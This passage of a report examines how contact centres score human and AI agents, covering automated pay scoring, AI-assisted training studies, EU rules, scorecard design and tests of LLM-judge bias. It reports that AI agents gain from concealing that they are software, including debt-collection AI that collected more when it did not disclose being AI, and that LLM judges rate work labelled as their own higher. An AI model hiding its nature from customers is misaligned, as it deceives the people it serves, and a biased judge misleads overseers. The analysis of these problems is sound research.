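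If judges do mark down agents they know to be software, the penalty falls on AI agents that disclose what they are, because their introduction appears in the transcript. An AI agent that hides this avoids the penalty and keeps any advantage from its wording. Rapport and sales targets already create an incentive for concealment, and the judge would add to it. A centre could reduce this effect by deleting the introduction before the judge grades any rubric item except disclosure.

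## What happens when human agents are held to AI-made standards

An employee may lose part of a bonus if an automated judge misreads their conversation, while the same error with an AI agent gives the company a wrong number on a dashboard. AI can also change what companies expect of staff without grading them. A manager who has watched an AI agent reply in a second may come to see a competent person as slow, and a centre may keep its old targets for staff after an AI agent has taken over the easy contacts.

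The evidence on these practices is uneven. AI feedback and AI-suggested replies have done well in careful studies at companies that used them to help staff. Most of the public information about automated scores and pay comes from workers and their unions.

### Automated scores and pay

In November 2025, Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. The recording typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates how positive or negative a conversation is. The 81.3% figure is for recording, so the share of agents the software also scores could be lower.

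Sentiment scores can change variable pay by up to 40%, according to interviews with union representatives in eight call centres, not the survey. For someone on a salary of £24,000 plus £3,000 of variable pay, that would be up to £1,200 a year. Eight call centres are too few to show how common such schemes are, and people with a grievance are probably more likely than others to talk to their union.

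The unexplained drops in some workers' scores don't prove that the software is unfair. The software scores every call instead of a few, and the supervisors who used to grade calls may have rarely failed anyone, like those in Danieli's study. But an agent who can't see the scoring criteria can't tell a stricter standard from a mistake, and doesn't know what to change.

Software suppliers and managers usually reassure staff that the tools analyse only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this and thought the software might also judge tone, react to accents and put neurodivergent employees at a disadvantage. Pannini and Benassi report these concerns but didn't test the software. A tool that analyses only the words could still penalise employees with an accent, because speech recognition may make more mistakes with their speech.

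Employees felt less negative about the tools where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Workplaces that allow appeals may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. In some call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others a review is hard to get. Many managers seemed to know little about how the software worked. They can listen to a call and judge it for themselves without understanding the algorithm, but they need to know which criteria it was scoring.

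An appeal can correct a score but not the scoring rules. Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, which left staff little say in how it would affect pay or discipline.

Co-op Legal Services, a British company that helps people with wills and probate, began using AI to score every customer call in the second half of 2026. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a system built on an OpenAI model. The system checks more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail, which they use in evaluating staff. Many of the callers are recently bereaved. One worker said that the system, unlike occasional compliance checks, monitors every word. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that workers called it "oppressive and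 dystopian" and that the company rejects this description.

The Co-op says the tool only supports staff and doesn't make decisions. But if managers almost never overrule a fail, the software is making the decision in practice. The share of verdicts they overrule would help to settle this. The company also uses the system partly to improve sales, which could conflict with the empathy it says it wants, since the kindest response to a grieving caller may be not to sell them anything.

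### When the feedback goes to a trainer

The best evidence that AI scoring can help staff comes from a large financial company in western Europe. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) covers 147 agents and nearly 188,000 calls there between February and December 2023. Most agents had a one-to-one training session about every two weeks, for which the trainer chose three of their recent calls. Both trainers and agents said these calls were often unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about them.

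The company then gave trainers data on every call. Its software labelled the topic and certain habits of speech, and measured how long the agent spoke, stayed silent or put the customer on hold. Two teams started using the data in May and two more in July, while a fifth continued without it. Fouarge and colleagues could therefore compare agents whose trainers had the data with agents whose trainers didn't. The company assigned incoming calls at random, so easier calls can't explain the result.

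Average handle time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%, in the researchers' preferred estimate, and by 11% and 14% in two others. New agents improved the most.

| Reduction in | Agents with under four months' experience | Agents with more |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | 17% (131 seconds) | 7% (41 seconds) |
| Speaking time | 15% | 9% |
| Time on hold | 19% | 5% (not significant) |
| Silence | 17% | 6% (not significant) |

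New agents seem to have gained mainly by filling gaps in their knowledge, so they less often had to put a customer on hold and ask a colleague. Experienced agents mostly talked more concisely.

Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, even though shorter calls can mean that agents are rushing people. The rise came mainly from new agents' calls. It was only marginally significant, and customers rated only about 7% of calls.

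Fouarge and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' answers were correct. This gap matters because the training reduced the share of experienced agents' calls with hedges such as "maybe" or "I think" by about 4 percentage points. The study counts hedging as poor communication because it can undermine a customer's confidence. Dropping the hedge is an improvement if the agent knows the answer, but if the agent is guessing, the customer loses a warning to check. A centre that coaches all hedging out of its staff could teach them to be confidently wrong, a fault Kaizo criticises in AI agents.

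The estimates are also less certain than one would expect from the number of calls. The company introduced the data one team at a time, and each team had a single trainer, so one trainer who was especially good at using the data could greatly affect the average.

Agents at this company couldn't see the dashboards either, but a trainer decided which feedback to pass on and explained it. The target for average handle time stayed at 600 seconds after the change. If the company had tied pay to the same labels, agents might have concentrated on avoiding filler words and neglected whatever the software didn't label, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

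### When a faster reply backfires

Companies can also give human agents some of an AI agent's speed by suggesting replies to them. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied this at an American meal-delivery company in 2021. The software read each customer's message and suggested an answer. The company gave it to 138 agents on different dates that were unrelated to their experience or performance, and the researchers analysed 256,934 conversations.

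Agents with the software replied 22% faster. Customers' sentiment at the end of the chat improved by about 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, or by 0.28 to 0.42 points with other statistical methods. New agents gained the most. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary for managers, the software was worth nearly five months' experience.

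The sentiment measure depends on how the customer signs off, often with a "thank you", so it may partly measure politeness. The institute's claim that AI made the chats more human is also open to doubt. It rests on a rise in empathetic messages per conversation, but agents with AI sent more messages overall, so the count could have risen without individual messages becoming warmer. The language model used for the count also labeled slightly too many messages as empathetic.

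Better replies helped less when the customer's problem came from another part of the company. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries after a new fulfilment centre opened. The software helped the agent identify the cause, and the company offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". The institute reports that sentiment barely improved in repeat complaints like this one. The paper's own estimates are less clear-cut, implying a gain of about 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.41 for cancellations, though the estimate for repeat complaints is imprecise. Either way, an agent who handles many repeat complaints could score badly because of faults elsewhere in the company, such as in the warehouse.

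When a chatbot had failed and passed customers to a person, very fast replies made the customers suspect that they were still talking to a bot. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that a longer delay helped to rebuild their trust. If a centre set the same response-time target for people and AI agents, it would reward staff for the fast replies that made these customers suspicious.

Chatbots were much worse in 2021, so customers may now mind less if a person resembles one. It may also be better for a centre to tell customers clearly that a person has taken over, and let the agent reply as soon as the answer is ready, than to make staff wait.

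In healthcare, pressure for speed could do more serious damage, because a hurried nurse has less time to ask about symptoms. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente say that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings above quality and safety. These are the nurses' accounts, not measurements of patient outcomes.

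### The contacts that are left

A centre can make a target harder for staff to meet without changing it, by giving the shorter calls to an AI agent. At the European financial company, calls about unemployment took 898 seconds on average and calls about pension payments took 487. Suppose a human agent handles 90 pension calls and 10 unemployment calls, averaging 528 seconds. If an AI agent takes over 80 of the pension calls, the human agent's average rises to about 690 seconds and misses the company's 600-second target, although no call has become longer.

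Christina McAllister, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in destinationCRM's *Should Machines Be Quality-Scoring Machines?* that human agents will need to perform at a higher level once AI handles more customer contacts. McAllister sees AI scoring as the most effective way to coach them. The argument makes sense if a higher level means solving harder problems. But a manager could easily take it to mean higher scores, which are less likely once AI handles the easy contacts.

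Pay can fall in the same way. Someone who earns a fixed amount per chat will earn less per hour if the short chats disappear and only the long ones remain. Alibaba's scheme gave its customer service workers some protection. Wang and colleagues explain that the company paid by the number of chats, and that it counted chats suitable for AI towards a worker's total whether the AI agent or the worker handled them.

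Under the same scheme, workers earned a quality bonus on chats that only people could handle and were paid by volume for the rest. They therefore had less financial reason to try hard on chats the AI agent handed over. This may have contributed to their low effort with frustrated customers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they kept up service quality when the handover was for a technical reason. Wang and colleagues put more weight on timing, since the customer was already angry and harder to win back by the time they took over.

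Workers with the AI agent in the experiment also switched away from their own chats less often and spent less time away from them, which fits the slightly higher ratings those chats received. However, Wang and colleagues warn that people who only supervise AI could become emotionally drained and lose their skills over time. The AI agent was in use for only 17 days, which is too short to test this or to see whether more staff would quit.

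#### How staff feel about working with AI

The meal-delivery company also asked its agents each day how happy they were, on a seven-point scale. Zhang and Narayandas (2025) found in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that people who worked only in chat were about two points happier once they had the AI software. People who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no AI help, became about one point less happy overall. They still felt better on days when they worked in chat, but worse on other days. The researchers think AI had raised these agents' expectations, so the same phone or email work now felt worse.

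Two points out of seven is a surprisingly large gain from suggested replies, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size. The software made both unhappy days and very happy days less common. In interviews, agents said they found solving a customer's problem rewarding. The suggested replies followed a pattern of offering help, apologising, validating the customer's feelings and giving thanks. Clicking on them may leave an agent with less sense of having helped.

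Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 agents at a power company's call centre for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*. With AI, the agents had less to type and memorise, but they also had to learn the system and meet its requirements, and they felt a new psychological burden.

The evidence on staff turnover is more encouraging, though it also concerns AI that assists agents. In 2023, Quartz described research in which newer agents became less likely to leave after they began using an AI assistant. With its help, agents with two months' experience performed as well as others with six. A centre that gives simple contacts to its AI agent may lose some of this advantage, because new staff would have fewer easy conversations to learn from.

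### Emotion recognition and human oversight

The disagreement in British call centres over whether the software judges tone would matter legally in the European Union. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which can include a voice but not the text of a transcript. A tool that detects irritation in an agent's voice would therefore generally be illegal in an EU call centre, while one that rates the wording of the transcript could be allowed.

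The AI Act also classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. According to Pannini and Benassi, its requirement for human oversight of these systems will apply from December 2027. Britain has no AI-specific legislation and relies on general principles and sector regulators. Pannini and Benassi want Britain to adopt stricter legal requirements for meaningful human oversight.

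Much will depend on what counts as meaningful oversight. A manager who has ten minutes to approve a month of automated scores is technically overseeing them. That manager would need the recording, the criteria, enough time to compare them and the authority to restore the agent's pay in order to correct a wrong score.

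## How a partly shared scorecard can be built and tested

A centre that wants to compare human and AI agents and improve both can sort the lines of its scorecard into three groups by how it will use the results. The first group makes up a shared score and covers outcomes that matter to the customer whoever replies, such as correct information, a solved problem and no need to contact the centre again. The second group covers duties such as checking identity, which get a pass or a fail and earn no points. The remaining lines are diagnostic. Supervisors use them to coach staff, and developers use them to fix software. Intercom's shared scorecard also has extra criteria for each kind of agent, but this design leaves such criteria out of the comparison.

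### The invented scorecard, sorted

| Line | Group | How the centre uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct information | Shared outcome | Compares each factual claim with the current policy |
| Problem resolved | Shared outcome | Checks the company's records as well as the conversation, and gives credit for a correct transfer |
| No repeat contact (new) | Shared outcome | Checks whether the customer came back about the same problem |
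| Identity check | Duty | Pass or fail, even if an app login does the checking |
| Compulsory statements | Duty | Pass or fail |
| Staying within authority (new) | Duty | Fails any agent who waives a fee without permission |
| Saying that the agent is software (new) | Duty, AI agents only | Pass or fail |
| Courtesy and empathy | Duty up to a minimum, diagnostic above it | Fails rudeness, and uses the rest for coaching or rewriting instructions |
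| Greeting, closing and record-keeping | Diagnostic | Coaching or repair |

In the earlier example, the AI agent beat the human agent by 87 to 82. On correct information and resolution alone, the human agent scores 85% and the AI agent 70%. The human agent leads on both lines, by 18 to 14 and 16 to 14, so changing the weights of those two lines cannot put the AI agent ahead on this combined score.

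Courtesy is the hardest item to classify as shared or separate. Customers value it, so a company could reasonably want it in the comparison. Customer ratings would measure it better than a reviewer's marks for sympathetic phrases, although surveys have the response problems described earlier.

For duties, the scorecard should count failures, because an average can hide a rare but serious one. If reviewers find no failures in n randomly chosen conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they find no missed identity checks in 300 calls, for example, the true rate could still be one in 100. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the centre has to review 3,000 calls and find no failures, and an employee who takes 100 calls a month needs two and a half years to reach that number. A centre can therefore rarely measure a rate that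 low for one person, though it can for a whole team.

### How Nubank calibrated its judges

If the centre wants to grade every conversation, an LLM judge will have to grade most of them. Nubank calibrated its judges before using them to choose between versions of its card-delivery agent. Gupta and colleagues report that three operations analysts answered a narrow yes/no question about each conversation and wrote down their reasons. The majority answer counted as the correct one.

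A program called GEPA then rewrote the judge's instructions over roughly 500 rounds. In each round, a stronger model proposed new wording based on the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons. Gupta and colleagues held out 30% of the conversations to measure accuracy at the end.

| What the judge checked | Labelled examples | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Short handwritten prompt | Tuned prompt |
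|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

With the handwritten prompt for the address check, which was about 12 lines long, the judge did worse than it would have by giving the same answer every time. It marked the agent down for not collecting an address even when the customer had only asked where a card was. The tuned prompt is about 80 lines long and tells the judge to first establish whether the customer needs a new card, whether the bank will post one, and whether it is going to the address on file. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from writing down what the analysts already knew, which would probably help human reviewers too.

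Even after tuning, the judge was wrong about one in four conversations in the delivery data. The 89% accuracy for addresses is uncertain because it is based on only 27 conversations (30% of 90). The judge got about 24 of them right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 72% to 96%.

Tuning also made different models agree more. On the card-reissue check, agreement between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rose from 0 to 0.745 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance. Under the old prompt, the smaller model had given every conversation the same answer. GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. But all seven models compared came from OpenAI, so the result may not hold for other developers' models. Models that agree can also make the same mistake.

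A centre has to repeat calibration for each grading tool it buys. In *Testing the Testers*, three commercial tools graded the same 60 calls and matched the human verdict 63%, 76% and 87% of the time. Three of the five researchers work for the company whose tool had the highest match rate.

#### Why a link with satisfaction doesn't show fairness

Nubank also checked whether its judges' scores predicted what customers thought. It compared ten new versions of the card-delivery agent with the original. The two versions that most reduced the judges' failure rate, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in transactional Net Promoter Score, at 37 points. A version that barely reduced the failure rate also had little gain in customer scores.

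This is better evidence than most centres have for their scorecards, but it comes from only 11 versions of one agent. Some of the later versions could also do things the original couldn't, such as reissue a card. An upgrade like that would please customers and raise the judges' scores even if the judges were poor at detecting smaller differences.

The link also can't show that the judges would be fair to people, because every version was software. Suppose a judge gives every AI conversation ten points too many. With X as the judge's score and Y as customer satisfaction,

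correlation(X + 10, Y) = correlation(X, Y)

The judge would predict satisfaction across AI versions just as well as before, even if it scored all of them ten points too high relative to the staff. Nubank's tuned address prompt includes an instruction to ignore messages from human agents, which suits its purpose but means that nobody has tested that judge on people. A centre that wants to compare human and AI agents needs further tests.

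### Sending similar contacts to both at random

To compare outcomes fairly, the centre lists the kinds of contact it would give to either a person or the AI agent. It assigns each contact of these kinds to one or the other at random, before anyone has worked on it. It counts the result under the original assignment, even if the AI agent later transfers the customer. Otherwise the AI agent's figures could improve just because it transferred the customers it failed to help.

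Random assignment doesn't have to cover the whole centre. The Chinese lender kept using it for a randomly chosen tenth of its larger debts. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the debt-collection study, explains that the lender also ran old and new versions of its AI caller side by side for a time and assigned cases to them at random. A centre could do the same to check whether last quarter's comparison still holds after an update.

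Another option is to script the contacts. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026) is a registered trial with a customer service company in which hired students play the customers. Each student gets 30 cards describing what to ask for, 15 for human agents and 15 for an AI agent, and isn't told which are which. An algorithm balances the tasks and the students between the two. Wu planned to send 574 enquiries to people and 654 to the AI agent. If the outcome were a success rate of around 80%, samples of that size could reliably detect a gap of about six percentage points. The trial was due to end in October 2026, and its registration contains no results. Its main weakness is that the students have no real problem at stake, such as a missing refund.

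If a lottery is impossible, the centre can adjust for difficulty. Wang and colleagues paired each of Alibaba's AI-handled chats with a human-handled one that was similar on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use statistical models that estimate how hard each test question is and how well each AI model does. That approach suits scripted cards, which many agents can attempt. A real call happens once, so the centre can only estimate how hard calls of that type are. Neither method can correct for something the centre didn't record, such as how angry the customer was at the start.

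Another company's result is a poor substitute for running a test. The Chinese lender's callers did badly at loan collection, but *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports randomised experiments in the same kind of work where AI agents did better than people. When the AI agents showed an emotion that suited the situation and didn't disclose that they were AI, they collected 49% to 94% more than people did.

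### Comparing the lines at equal outcomes

The centre also needs to know which scorecard lines mean the same thing for people and software. It can find groups of conversations, such as billing questions or lost cards, in which staff and the AI agent solved the same share of problems, and then compare their scores on one line, here courtesy, within each group. The numbers below are invented.

| Problems solved, by both | Human agents' courtesy score | AI agent's courtesy score |
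|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 19 |
| 75% | 15 | 19 |
| 90% | 18 | 19 |

The staff's courtesy scores rise with the share of problems solved, but the AI agent's don't, so this centre should keep courtesy as a diagnostic measure.

A constant gap would be less of a problem. If the AI agent scored 15, 18 and 21 on a longer scale, its scores would always be three points higher but rise just as fast. Sühr and colleagues call this weaker condition metric invariance. The centre could then compare improvements, since a three-point rise would mean the same for both, but not the scores themselves.

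In Alibaba's experiment, chats the AI agent finished alone got lower ratings but not significantly more repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower ratings probably reflect how the AI agent communicated rather than whether it solved the problem. A centre that used ratings to measure resolution would therefore have scored the AI agent too low.

The comparison depends on an outcome measure that is fair to both human and AI agents. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with tests in several languages. The standard method needs groups of equal ability, but the language affects how well a model performs overall. For a contact centre, a completed refund in the company's records is a safer basis for matching than a judge's opinion that the problem was solved. Even then, the AI agent may really be more courteous than a person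 who solves just as many problems, and the test can't rule that out. It shows whether courtesy scores are equally good evidence about outcomes for both kinds of agent, which a manager needs to know before using the scores for prediction.

### Changing only the label

To find out whether the judge treats AI agents differently from human ones, the centre can take a few hundred transcripts from both and remove names and introductions. The judge grades each transcript in three versions, one labelled as a human agent's, one labelled as an AI agent's and one with no label. Each grading starts a new session, and the order is random. Because judges change some verdicts even when the transcript and label stay the same, the centre repeats every grading several times. With 200 transcripts, three versions, six scorecard lines and five repeats, the test takes 18,000 requests and costs about $2 to $31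 at the prices Laskar and colleagues recorded.

Popov (2026) ran this kind of test on general writing in *Same Text, Different Filename*. Three recent models gave four texts by Popov a quality mark out of ten, 152 times for each text under each of six filenames. When the filename included an AI model's name rather than a person's name or none, GPT-6.1 Sol marked the texts 0.09 points lower on average and Gemini 4 Argon 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked them 0.12 higher.

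Those averages are small, but the effects on some individual texts were larger. Gemini gave one text 0.24 points more under the name Chen than under the name Sergey, and another 0.35 points less, so the average difference was close to zero. Popov then repeated the test with 90 texts that AI models had written. This time all three judges gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI model's name than under a person's. A centre should therefore check the results separately for each type of call, such as refunds and complaints, and for human and AI transcripts.

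It should also test the exact set-up it uses. When Popov gave Claude one of the texts as an uploaded file instead of pasting it into the prompt, the label's effect reversed.

Labels may matter more if the judge believes it is grading its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas that models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style couldn't reveal the source. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness. But calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its average rating by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Rating story ideas is very different from grading customer service, but the result is a good reason to hide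 from the judge which model an AI agent runs on.

Changing the label can't reveal a preference for machine-style wording, because the wording stays the same. To test for that preference, the centre needs to have experts grade a sample from both kinds of agent and then compare the judge's errors on each. The experts shouldn't see labels either, because labels can influence people too. In the Princeton experiment on literary style, reported in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose the AI's text 48% of the time when the labels were true and 62% when they were swapped.

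### Following customers for weeks

A problem can seem resolved on the day and come back later. To catch this, the centre links each customer's contacts across phone, chat and email, and counts how many customers return about the same problem. It attributes the result to the agent randomly assigned to the first contact.

Alibaba counts repeat contacts within seven days, and 43% of the chats in its experiment were followed by one. Many of those repeats must have causes outside the agent's control, so the centre should compare repeat rates between the randomly assigned groups. It needs nearly 10,000 contacts in each group to reliably detect a rise from 43% to 45%.

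The follow-up period should match the time frame the agent promised. If a refund takes ten working days, a customer who never receives it has no reason to call within seven. Some customers also give up without calling again, so the centre should check its own records for refunds that agents promised but nobody issued.

Some harm takes even longer to appear. The Chinese lender's borrowers were still missing more payments a year after a few days of AI calls, and Choi and colleagues found lasting damage even when the AI had called for only one day. Most centres can't wait a year before choosing a scorecard, but they can keep records of the randomly assigned groups and check their outcomes again later.

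### What standards bodies offer

Standards bodies' 2026 guidance supports parts of this approach but doesn't provide the whole procedure. COPC (2026) announced common performance standards in February that fit shared outcomes and duties, but they don't establish whether a courtesy score means the same thing for people and software. ISO is also revising its standard for companies that use contact centres, and the revision reached the working-draft stage in November.

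NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for testing AI "are only beginning to emerge". A later NIST draft, which ANSI (2026) summarises, helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on a universal test. NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, leaves AI agents out of its best-practice document because evaluating them raises extra problems, such as reliability and the design of the software around the model. All of this guidance is for AI systems, so a centre that wants to compare them with employees still has to design much of the test itself.

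### Costs, rare cases and a lower bar

The tests take more work than a scorecard alone. *Testing the Testers* estimates that an analyst can review 30 to 50 conversations thoroughly in a day. If three analysts each label 400, that takes about 30 working days in total, and the centre has to repeat some of it when policies change. The tests can also leave customers worse off. In the earlier example, the AI agent solved 40% of hard contacts and staff solved 60%, so for every 100 hard contacts that the lottery assigns to the AI agent, about 20 more customers go without a solution than if staff had handled them. Nubank limited this kind of risk by launching each new version on 1% of its traffic.

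Hard cases also tend to be rare. A centre needs about 385 contacts of a given type in each group to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one. If that type makes up one contact in 200, each group has to handle 77,000 contacts to produce enough of them. A small centre will never handle that many, and would do better to use scripted cases and have experts read every real case of that type.

Managers also lose their single headline figure. They can report the shared outcome score, but they must report duty failures alongside it, because an agent that solves 85% of problems but occasionally lets an impostor into an account isn't a good agent. This is awkward for an outsourcing company whose contract sets one quality target. However, the old total was misleading because it ranked the agent that gave more wrong answers higher.

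The most serious objection to separate diagnostic lists is that a company could use them to hide a lower standard. Calabrio's AI list for banking had no identity check, and a manager whose AI agent keeps failing a duty could similarly reclassify that duty as a matter for repair. To guard against this, the centre can keep a single list of outcomes and duties and require a written reason for any line that applies to only one kind of agent. It should remove a line from the comparison only if the matched scores show that the line works differently for people and software, and it should decide this before it knows which agent would benefit.
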